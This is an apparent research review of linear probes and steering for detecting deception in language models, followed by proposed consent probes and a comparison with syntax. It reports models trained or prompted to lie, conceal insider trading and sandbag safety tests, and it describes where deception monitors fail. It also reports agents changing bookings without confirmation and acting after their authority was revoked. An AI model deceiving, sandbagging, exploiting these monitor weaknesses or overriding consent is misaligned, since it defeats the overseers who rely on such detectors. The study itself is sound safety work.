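The first detectors were trained to tell true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell did this with small neural networks that took a model's activations as input. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these detectors for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

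| Test statements | Last layer (%) | Fourth from last (%) | Eighth from last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, not negated | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, some negations in training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |

The probes in the middle row did worse than guessing, as they would if they mostly ignored the word "not". The probes in the last row were trained on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, but still did little better than chance.

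Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second if one of them is close to 0. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every plain statement and 0.03 to every negated one has a loss of only 0 + 0.03² = 0.0009, although it detects only the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's probes usually did almost exactly this, despite a normalisation step meant to prevent it, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

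Their deeper objection is that many properties almost coincide with truth. "True and commonly believed" would pass the same consistency check, because the probabilities of any claim and its denial add to 1. It would also match nearly all the labels in a set of textbook facts. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they already know, so they can't easily collect examples that distinguish this property from truth.

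In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues reported a remedy for the failure on negations. They found that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. Their classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

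### The instruction-pair probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tried in 2025 to detect the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present it as the model's own reply under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person.
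3. Discard the last five tokens of the reply, so that the probe stops around "The blue whale is the", where the sentence could still become true or false.
4. Train a linear probe on the activations for the remaining tokens to predict which instruction the model received.
5. To score a new reply, average the probe's output over its tokens.

The reply is identical in both conditions, so word counts can't separate them, and any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety test, but it also raised false alarms on completely honest replies. Later work found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play.

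The method was less reliable on a smaller model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) rebuilt it for Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe scored 0.992 on a test set built like the training data, where the same reply counts as honest or deceptive depending only on the system prompt. On a set where the honest and deceptive replies themselves differ, the best score was 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that model size explains the gap.

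### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B to find which training choices matter, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

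They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than the content of a statement. The result also casts some doubt on the idea of a single deception direction. If every instruction to deceive put the model in the same state, the wording should matter much less.

They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies.

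| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the specialised probes, chosen afterwards for each dataset | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

With the original instructions, the probe was already almost perfect on a dataset of explicitly prompted lies, scoring 0.984, while the best specialised probe scored 0.985. On a part of MASK that pressures models to contradict known facts, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. A probe for concealment did best on deliberate underperformance, but only raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657.

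Choosing the best probe after seeing the results inflates the 0.797, since the best of many probes will be partly lucky. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are at least partly real. On artificial datasets, each written to contain one kind of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the original probe in 12.

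The scores of different probes were also correlated. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies behaved similarly, while the counterfeiting probe behaved differently. This suggests that there is more than one distinct signal but fewer than 16.

The gap between 0.797 and 0.993 is harder to interpret. A line can separate honest from deceptive replies within almost any one dataset, but the line differs between datasets. This may be because the model represents several kinds of deception. Or it may represent only one, and probes trained within a dataset also rely on that dataset's wording, as many harm probes did.

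*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and searched for a small set that would make the probe transfer better. With about 8 to 15 components, the two lower scores rose to roughly 0.93 and 0.83. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data, so that data did contain a usable signal, and the ordinary probe had relied on the wrong components.

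However, the search chose the components using labelled examples from the dataset it was predicting. When a language model chose components from descriptions of the texts that activated them, the score was 0.881 on one dataset but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. Only five components appeared in the sets for more than one dataset, so the useful signal doesn't seem to be a single direction. Yoo and Skapars didn't intervene on any of the components.

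The best evidence for a single signal of deception comes from *Rift* (2026), which converts the activations of different models into a common code. A probe trained on Qwen could then detect deception in two other model families, and one trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But perfect scores in four languages suggest that the test was easy in other respects. Transfer between languages also doesn't show that a probe would transfer between kinds of deception, such as a bluff and an omission.

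Smith and colleagues warn that deception may have no common mechanism. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, even if no part of the program represents that concept. It may find each move through a general search. A model's deceptive answers could likewise come from general reasoning about goals and listeners. Smith and colleagues doubt that a language model works exactly like the chess program, but they expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms.

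### Truth and compliance

The original probe flagged a truthful answer from Gemma as deceptive. The prompt had cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may count the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this confusion in a simple game. The prompt gives the model the value of a flag, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

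| Who asks | True value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies can't know whether it has learned the true value or the answer the situation calls for, because the two are identical there. In conversations with rivals they are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true value is a, its AUROC for the answer the situation calls for is 1 − a.

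Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals. This probe had in effect tracked the answer the game called for, with an AUROC of 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so the truth could still be recovered from them.

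The comparison isn't quite fair, because the mixed training set had about twice as many examples and included labelled lies, which a company monitoring its model may not have. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the mixed probe may just be reading a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which suggests that it can also read a value the model has computed. But no model reliably deceived rivals in that version.

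Passing a test on honest conversations doesn't show what a probe has learned. In Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained with different versions of the instruction to deceive rivals were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Syntax researchers avoid this problem by testing on sentences with attractors, in which the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. Conversations with rivals similarly separate truth from compliance, because the model has been told to deceive them.

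Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the 0.374 on MASK, but other probes also seem to fail to distinguish truth from compliance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false claims, especially when true and false answers followed the same role prompt.

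To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the compliance test, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe must choose between "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. The other tests make the false answer more likely than the true one, or give the model a character who privately believes something false. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts and answers that conflict with an instruction, the same remedy as Jayabahu's mixed training.

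### Knowledge and persona

A linear probe may have trouble detecting lies because a lie is a mismatch between two things, the true answer and the answer the model gives. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and represents the true answer along one direction and the answer it is about to give along another, with yes as 1 and no as −1. Its honest answers are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its lies are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any weighted sum of the two numbers has the same average for honest answers as for lies, so no linear probe can separate them. A linear probe can detect a lie only if the network has already computed whether the two answers match, or if one of them is the same in every example.

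*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the reply stays the same whether it is true or false. Some models reply "I do not know the answer" both to hazardous questions that they can answer and to other questions that they can't, so the only relevant difference is whether the model can answer.

They built two kinds of direction without using any labelled lies from the tests. A persona direction is the model's average activation when playing deceptive characters minus its average when playing honest ones. A knowledge direction is the difference between the model's average activations for the same denial, written after 60 questions it could answer and after 60 that nobody could. The table shows the AUROC for separating false denials from honest ones with the same wording. The last column gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

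| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

A few random directions exceed 0.7, so 0.5 would be a weak baseline. The false and honest denials answer different questions, so a direction can separate them by topic. The knowledge direction beat the random ones clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The knowledge direction may also partly reflect topic, because a text classifier could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

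The persona directions mostly responded to the wording of a denial, whether or not it was true. Al Zami and colleagues got better results when they added characters who feign ignorance, along with honest ones who admit ignorance or give the answer. On Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the resulting direction transferred better across different kinds of lie than ordinary probes trained on a single dataset, but on Qwen it did worse. Its average on Llama was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for the probes.

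This direction probably does not represent deception. A direction derived from flattering characters and no deceptive ones transferred slightly better on Llama when the dataset with the false denials was left out (0.936 against 0.917). Both directions may reflect a general willingness to say what suits the situation.

Even the better detectors would make poor monitors. Al Zami and colleagues compared six, and with a cut-off that flagged 1% of honest answers, each caught less than half of the lies on every model.

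### Steering deception

If a model uses a deception direction, changing it should make the model more or less deceptive. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this on Llama-3.1-70B using two directions, one derived from cases where the model was told to deceive and the other from cases where it only had an incentive to. The table gives average deception scores, assigned by another language model on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts that gave an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so.

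| Kind of deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

The effects were large and went the predicted way. In the few scenarios where the model had fabricated something, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest on average, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction.

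The two directions were partly alike, with a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission when Luikham computed them from the model's replies. But the directions used for steering came from the end of the prompt, where the cosine was close to zero at layer 35, just above the steered layers. A probe at that position detected spontaneous deception barely better than chance. The best place to detect deception was therefore a poor guide to the best place to change it, and different directions may produce deception through different mechanisms.

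Bajwa and Poesio compared the smaller Llama's judgement of deception with its behaviour. They had the model read a conversation and say whether the assistant was being deceptive, and steered only the activations for the conversation. On honest conversations like those in training, adding twice the average difference in activations between honest and deceptive examples moved the answer towards "yes" by 1.53 times the normal gap between the model's answers for the two kinds. On the unfamiliar role-play conversations, the same steering moved the answer by about a third of the gap.

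They then steered the model while it wrote its own replies. On two unfamiliar datasets, deceptiveness scores moved by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, which they describe as flat, while strong steering often made the text less coherent. Each average covered only 24 replies, and the language model that scored them had not been checked against human raters, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the direction seems to affect whether the model recognises deception more than whether it deceives.

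Other interventions leave the same doubt about what a direction represents. Adding a persona direction made Llama 3.3 disclose an unfavourable fact less often, lowering its average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, but the model also took on the manner of the deceptive characters. In Jayabahu's game, adding the direction that perfectly revealed the truth did almost nothing to make the lying Gemma model tell it. The model answered truthfully at most twice in 1,000 trials.

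### Deception on the five tests

Probes often detect deception within a single dataset with scores above 0.99. But they are mostly not selective, because they also respond to compliance, role-play, likelihood or the wording of a denial. Mixed training helps, and the knowledge direction retains some signal even when the words are identical, but that signal reflects the model's knowledge, which is only one part of a lie.

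Deception probes generalise unevenly. Luikham's probes for spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, and those for instructed deception were 89% accurate on spontaneous deception. But probes trained to distinguish between kinds of instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. *Did You Lie* reports that activation-based detectors do much worse when researchers train a model to lie than when they prompt it to.

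Deception partly passes the test of use, mainly because of Luikham's steering results on one model. It fails the test of unity on current evidence. Different kinds of deception share some structure, but the best probe depends on the kind, and recognising deception seems partly separate from deceiving.

Even a probe that passed all five tests on these datasets might not detect strategic deception, because nearly all the examples come from models that were told or trained to deceive, or were given a deceptive role. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on such examples might also work on a model pursuing its own aims, but nobody yet has enough confidently labelled examples to test this.

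## Consent

Removing a patient's appendix is treatment if she consents to the operation, but would normally be an assault if she doesn't. Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone, yet a description of the act itself may not show whether the person consented.

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that trained a probe to detect consent inside a language model or intervened on a model's representation of consent. Any claim about what such a study would find is therefore a forecast, though there is some evidence of how models judge consent when asked.

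The closest work on activations concerns privacy. It builds on contextual integrity, a theory in which the appropriateness of a disclosure depends on the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent. In an example from *Context Reasoner* (2025), hospitals need consent to share anonymised patient records with researchers. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that models encode the type of information, the recipient and the condition in functionally independent sets of directions. *NeuroFilter* (2026) proposes probes that detect when someone is seeking an inappropriate disclosure. Neither of these 2026 papers separates consent from other conditions.

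### What counts as consent

Consent to medical research requires that people understand what they are joining, are capable of deciding, and decide voluntarily, according to *RESPECT*, which describes a chatbot for explaining studies to participants. A lie, delirium or a threat can therefore each undermine consent, even when a person says yes.

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. On one account it is a state of mind, so a patient consents if she is willing to let the doctor go ahead, whatever she says. On another it is a communicated act, such as signing a form or nodding. A third account requires both. *Dangerous Liaisons* (Bianchi, 2022) reviews theories that treat sexual consent as a communicated act. Critics object that talk of consent and refusal casts one person as asking and the other as merely answering, and some prefer to analyse invitations or offers.

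Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud, which contradicts the prevailing view among theorists. Sommers also recounts that in Bill Cosby's sexual assault case, the first jury deadlocked over whether the woman had consented, and the second asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. Anyone who labels examples of consent for a probe will face the same disagreements.

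### A relation among people and acts

Consent is a relation between a person, an act and another party. Ana can let a doctor give her an injection without letting a student do it, and without letting the doctor take blood. She can also change her mind. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if a user revokes consent while several AI agents are working on a task, the revocation may not reach all of them.

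The word "agreed" does little to establish consent by itself, just as an attractor (a nearby noun that isn't the subject) doesn't determine a verb's number. To judge whether a patient consented to an injection, a model has to connect the agreement with the right patient, act and doctor, and ignore any other agreement in the text.

Consent is harder to track than a subject's grammatical number. The number is usually visible on one noun, while a threat or lie that undermines consent can appear anywhere in a text, including long after the person agrees. Training also puts less pressure on a model to track consent, since many stories about surgery never mention whether the surgeon had permission.

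A linear probe for consent might do the last step of the computation itself, which is a different danger from the one with lies, where a linear probe might miss what the model had not computed. Suppose a model separately records whether a patient said yes, was informed, was free from threats, was competent and had not withdrawn, each as 1 or 0. A linear probe can add up the five numbers and subtract 4.5, so that valid consent scores 0.5 and any failure brings the score to −0.5 or less. The probe would be perfectly accurate even if the model never combined the five records into anything like consent.

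### How models judge consent when asked

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated an experiment in which someone agrees to a medical procedure, to sex or to a police search. The person either thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't, or is incapable of it. Whether the person could reflect mattered more to human participants than whether they did, with the validity of consent rated at 5.98 out of 7 for careful deciders, 6.38 for careless ones and 4.78 for incapable ones.

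The models rated careless consent lower than careful consent, which is closer to the usual academic view that valid consent must be autonomous. GPT-4's ratings averaged 6.18, while Llama 2's averaged only 2.22. Llama 2 usually rated consent as invalid even when a capable adult had thought carefully. Across the nine combinations of person and situation, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, which was not statistically significant. In the same paper, its judgements of when deception is permissible correlated with people's at 0.96.

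Newer models also give low ratings. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gave eight models a case from Sommers's work. A customer buys something mainly for the reward points and plans to donate the item to charity. The clerk lies either about what the item is, selling a camera as a bicycle, or about the points. The models played 202 fictional people, each randomly assigned one of the two lies. Arbel ran each person in a fresh session so that a model couldn't make its answers consistent across sessions.

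| Average rating out of 7 | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, according to people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Consent, according to the models | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered, according to the models | 5.00 | 6.41 |

Both people and models rated the lie about the points as more important to the customer but less damaging to consent. Seven of the eight models showed this pattern for consent, although the average difference was a third of the human one. Arbel takes the pattern as a sign that models have learned how ordinary people reason, since legal doctrine would predict the reverse. Sommers's article, which includes the test cases, was available online and may also have been in the models' training data. Arbel suggests, tentatively, that post-training makes models less likely to say that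 anyone has consented.

Models judge consent better when it is explicit. In *Exploring How Large Language Models Understand Sexual Communication in Hypothetical Sexual Situations*, four models judged seven scenarios. They agreed with eight gender-based violence experts when someone clearly said yes or no, but disagreed with them about intoxication.

A model's answer about consent can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the facts. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave three models 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' autonomy. In one case, a teacher had brought a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow to hospital. When asked if the surgeon could proceed with a non-urgent operation, Gemini 1.5 answered yes, because surgery was in the child's interest. When asked if the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", it answered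 no, because a guardian had to agree. The model could apply the rule but didn't until the question mentioned consent. Across all the cases, Gemini initially agreed with a panel of doctors on 22 of 44, no better than chance. Better prompts raised this to 38, though Mugu and colleagues refined the prompts on the same cases.

Behaviour is an even less reliable guide. *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) has a category for consent and autonomy, but gives its top score to models that refuse the request, so it shares the problem of datasets that equate harm with refusal. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six chatbots for messages excusing digital abuse. Four almost never refused, whether or not the prompt said that the victim had withdrawn consent. A short legal warning before the request made all six refuse nearly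 every time, so the models that complied without it may still have been able to recognise the problem.

*Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get confirmation before changing a booking or an order. An agent based on Anthropic's Haiku broke this rule in 29 of 128 runs when customers pressured it. In the first set of runs, it made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and 8 of these still earned full marks because the database ended up as expected. Checking only the outcome would have missed the lack of consent. Agents can also act after consent is withdrawn. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), agents often finished a task after its owner had silently changed their authority, but did so much less often when notified.

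### Pairs with the same words

A probe trained on ordinary stories could succeed by detecting words like "threatened" or "refused". The pairs proposed below avoid this by using exactly the same words in both versions. Nobody has yet tried them on a model.

| What undermines consent | Shared opening | Ending with consent | Ending without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about the act | The doctor filled a syringe and told Ana it was a vaccine, not a sedative. She agreed to the injection. | It was a vaccine, not a sedative. | It was a sedative, not a vaccine. |
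| Withdrawal | The doctor asked Ana twice about an injection, then gave it. | She refused on Monday and agreed on Tuesday. | She agreed on Monday and refused on Tuesday. |
| Threat | Ana agreed because she wanted the injection, and Ben agreed because the doctor threatened him. | The doctor injected Ana, not Ben. | The doctor injected Ben, not Ana. |
| Incapacity | Ana agreed while lucid, and Ben agreed while delirious. | The doctor injected Ana, not Ben. | The doctor injected Ben, not Ana. |

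A classifier that counts words must give both versions of a pair the same score, so its accuracy would be 50% and its AUROC 0.5. The same is true of a rule that treats "agreed" as consent, or a probe on the average of fixed word vectors. A classifier that counts phrases could still learn that "injected Ben" means no consent. To prevent this, half the examples should swap the names, or swap "vaccine" and "sedative". The withdrawal examples should vary the days and sometimes mention the later answer first.

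After the swaps, knowing only who received the injection or only who was threatened doesn't help. A linear probe can't compute from those two facts whether they concern the same person, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already combined them.

Before probing a model, researchers should have people rate the pairs and have the model answer questions about them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that some older models' moral ratings hardly changed when a small rewording reversed the meaning. GPT-3.5, for instance, largely failed to distinguish a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners from one to free rightfully convicted ones. If a model's answers don't distinguish the two versions in a pair, a probe's failure is little evidence about where the model represents the concept.

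To test whether consent is unified, researchers could train a probe on three of the pairs and test it on the fourth. If the model only has separate records of lies, withdrawals, threats and incapacity, training on the first three should not teach the probe to use the last, and it should score about 0.5. A high score would suggest a common signal. That signal might just be that the doctor behaved badly, so researchers would also need pairs in which bad behaviour leaves consent intact. For example, Ana and Ben could both freely accept injections, after which the doctor mocks Ana and thanks Ben in one version and does the reverse in the other. A probe for Ana's consent should give the same output for both versions.

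### What an intervention should change

Researchers should read the activations before they ask the model anything about consent. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe may detect the answer a model is about to give instead of the concept behind it.

They could then take a story without consent, set its activation along the proposed direction to the value from the version with consent, and ask the model whether the doctor was entitled to give the injection and whether the doctor wronged the patient. If the direction represents consent, the first answer should move towards yes and the second towards no. A direction that only promotes "no", as the refusal direction seemed to do in the work on harm, would push both answers towards no.

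As with grammatical number, researchers could express the change as a share of the full difference between the two versions. Intervening on random directions should produce a much smaller change. The model's answers about who received the injection and whether that person said yes should stay the same. If Ana agreed to an injection from the doctor, the intervention shouldn't make the model answer that a student was entitled to give it. If it does, the direction might represent approval in general, with no link to a particular act or party.

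A good probe score would not guarantee that what the probe detects affects the model's answers. *The Culture Within* (2026) found a sparse-autoencoder feature that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87, whether a model would depart from a cultural norm stated in its prompt. Switching the feature on changed the model's answers by only 3.5 points more than switching on a random feature, and the margin of error for that difference included zero.

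### Telling the accounts of consent apart

The three accounts agree about all four pairs, though for partly different reasons. In the deception pair, Ana was never willing to have a sedative and never gave permission for one. A patient who is threatened or delirious may be willing and say so, but the conditions for valid consent are not met.

Separating the accounts requires cases where what a patient has decided differs from what she has told the doctor. In one new pair of cases, Ana agrees to an injection, later changes her mind, and tells either "her diary, not the doctor" or "the doctor, not her diary". In another pair, she has agreed only to a scan, later decides to allow an injection too, and again tells either her diary or the doctor. The doctor gives the injection in all four cases. The table shows whether Ana consents to it on each account.

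| Account | Changed her mind, told her diary | Changed her mind, told the doctor | Decided to allow it, told her diary | Decided to allow it, told the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Communicated act | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No | No | Yes |

Each of the three accounts of consent gives a different pattern. Researchers should ask the model whether Ana consented, not whether the doctor was at fault, because a doctor can't be expected to know what is in a diary and questions about blame would blur the pattern. Probes might still recover all three patterns, much as they recover rival kinds of parse tree. But unlike those trees, the accounts predict different answers, so an intervention could show which pattern the model's answers depend on.

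Two further variations would compare theory with popular opinion. In the first, the doctor tells the truth about the vaccine but lies about its price. On the standard legal view, this invalidates Ana's consent if the price matters to her, but laypeople would probably be more willing to say she consented. In the second, Ana is competent but agrees without thinking. In existing results, models sided with theorists about careless consent and with ordinary people about lies, so a model may not follow any one account throughout.

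### A forecast for the five tests

A linear probe will probably detect consent in ordinary stories with high accuracy, but much of that accuracy will come from words such as "threatened". Accuracy should drop on the pairs of stories that use the same words, and drop more in small models. It will probably drop again on unfamiliar ways of undermining consent, such as intoxication, where models already disagree with experts.

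Interventions have a fair chance of changing a model's answers when the question mentions consent, as in the case of the broken elbow, but they seem less likely to change what an agent does when nobody has raised the subject. A single representation of consent is the least likely result, since a model can recognise lies, threats and withdrawals separately and rarely has to combine them. The forecast would be wrong if a probe trained on three of the four pairs also worked on the fourth, and if moving activations along the probe's direction changed the model's judgement of what the doctor may do without also giving the student permission.

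## How far the record on syntax carries over to values

Language models track grammatical number much as a linguist would predict, and they use the same attention heads for several filler–gap constructions. Probes for harm and deception often detect phrasing or compliance instead. Early syntax probes had similar problems, so better methods might eventually identify how models represent harm, as they did for number. How likely that is depends on whether value categories share the features that made number easy to study.

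### Labels and agreement

Researchers score a probe against human labels, so mistakes in the labels limit how well even a perfect probe can do. Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 − e against one annotator's labels, where e is the annotator's error rate. If annotators agree 98% of the time, e is about 1% and the ceiling is 0.99; if they agree 82% of the time, e is 10% and the ceiling is 0.90. A probe that scores above the ceiling has probably learned the annotators' shared habits or some feature of the dataset. This limit did not apply to many harm probes, because their labels recorded only which dataset a prompt came from. Their scores of 98% or more are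 therefore weak evidence of whether people would agree.

Raw agreement is also hard to compare between syntax and values. If 5% of prompts are harmful, two annotators who each pick 5% of prompts at random will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these prompts, 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. If annotators choose among 45 word classes and would agree by chance 8% of the time, the same 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.95.

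Much of the agreement on syntax comes from the annotators' manual. In "dogs sleep in the garden", annotators who follow Universal Dependencies will link "sleep" to "garden", while those who follow the rival scheme will link it to "in". Agreement within each scheme doesn't show which analysis is right. A detailed policy can produce similar agreement about misuse, as the fixed questions about cyberattacks did for the Beam probe. But that project also excluded conflicting cases, and the study of moral and other norms kept only pairs that passed its raters' checks. Agreement on the remaining cases is high partly because these studies removed the disputed ones, which are the cases that could distinguish rival accounts of harm or consent.

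Unlike harm, deception and consent, grammatical number can be checked against ordinary usage. English speakers write "the keys are" whatever a manual says, and a model learns from what they write. Usage doesn't settle what counts as consent, because most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud and most theorists disagree. Annotators could agree unanimously about deception and still be wrong, because the right label depends on what the model believes.

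Syntactic categories aren't perfectly sharp either. *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026) describes a feature for grammatical subjects in language models. The feature is shared across languages, but it represents the subjects of passive sentences as less subject-like. Values can therefore be matters of degree and still be possible to find. Researchers could collect ratings of harm and check whether activations follow them. It is a bigger problem if two groups of people rank the same cases in opposite orders, because no single direction can match both rankings.

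### What training rewards

A model learns a category more readily if the category helps it predict text. The benefit depends on how much the category improves a prediction and how often the category matters. When Pythia-1b makes the right verb form 32 times as likely as the wrong one, the right form gets 32/33 of their combined probability, and the model's loss on that choice is −log(32/33) = 0.03. A model that ignored grammatical number and gave each form half the probability would have a loss of log 2 = 0.69, so tracking number lowers the loss by 0.66 per choice.

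English doesn't require a choice between singular and plural at every verb. "Walked" is the same after "key" and "keys", and only present-tense verbs and "was" or "were" change. Suppose the choice comes up once in 30 words, while consent decides an equally clear choice once in 30,000. Tracking grammatical number would then lower the training loss by an average of 0.022 per word, and tracking consent would lower it by 0.000022. The frequencies are invented, but they show how a category that matters a great deal to people can have almost no effect on the training loss.

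Even if choices that depend on consent came up only once in 30,000 words, a trillion words of text would contain over 30 million of them. Pseudoclefts such as "what she bought was the book" are also rare, yet models handle them with the same attention heads as the more common filler–gap constructions. A model might likewise handle consent with whatever it has learned about permission, promises and ownership, which come up much more often. Researchers looking for consent would then find something real but broader.

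Consent is harder still because the relevant parts of a text can be far apart. Futrell and others think that language models learn a language more easily when related elements are close together, and they attribute this bias to next-word prediction rather than the transformer design. A subject is usually near its verb, but a threat that invalidates someone's agreement may come several pages before the agreement.

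Post-training puts more direct pressure on values, but it rewards what a model writes. Training a model to refuse certain requests encourages it to distinguish those requests from the ones it accepts, and harmfulness can remain a different signal, as it did in Llama 2. Post-training did make moral-foundation directions in one Llama model more consistent, and it brought the privacy and hate speech directions in Olmo closer to a general harm direction. It can also reward the opposite of what a developer wants from a deployed model, and a concept can survive such training while its connection to the model's behaviour changes completely. In the main game that Jayabahu used, a model earned 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival and lost 2 for a true one. It lost only 1 point for each lie to an ally, so lying to everyone would still have earned 0.25 points on average.

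### Probes after further training

Further training doesn't change the fact that "keys" is plural. It may change the mechanism that handles the plural, as it did in Pythia-1b, but researchers could find the new mechanism with the same sentences and labels. With deception, training can also change which labels are correct. "The system is secure" is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and further training may alter that belief or the model's reason for making the statement.

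Probes for deception have deteriorated even when training did not target them. Jayabahu, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on material outside the probe's own domain. That is worse than chance (0.5), though results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

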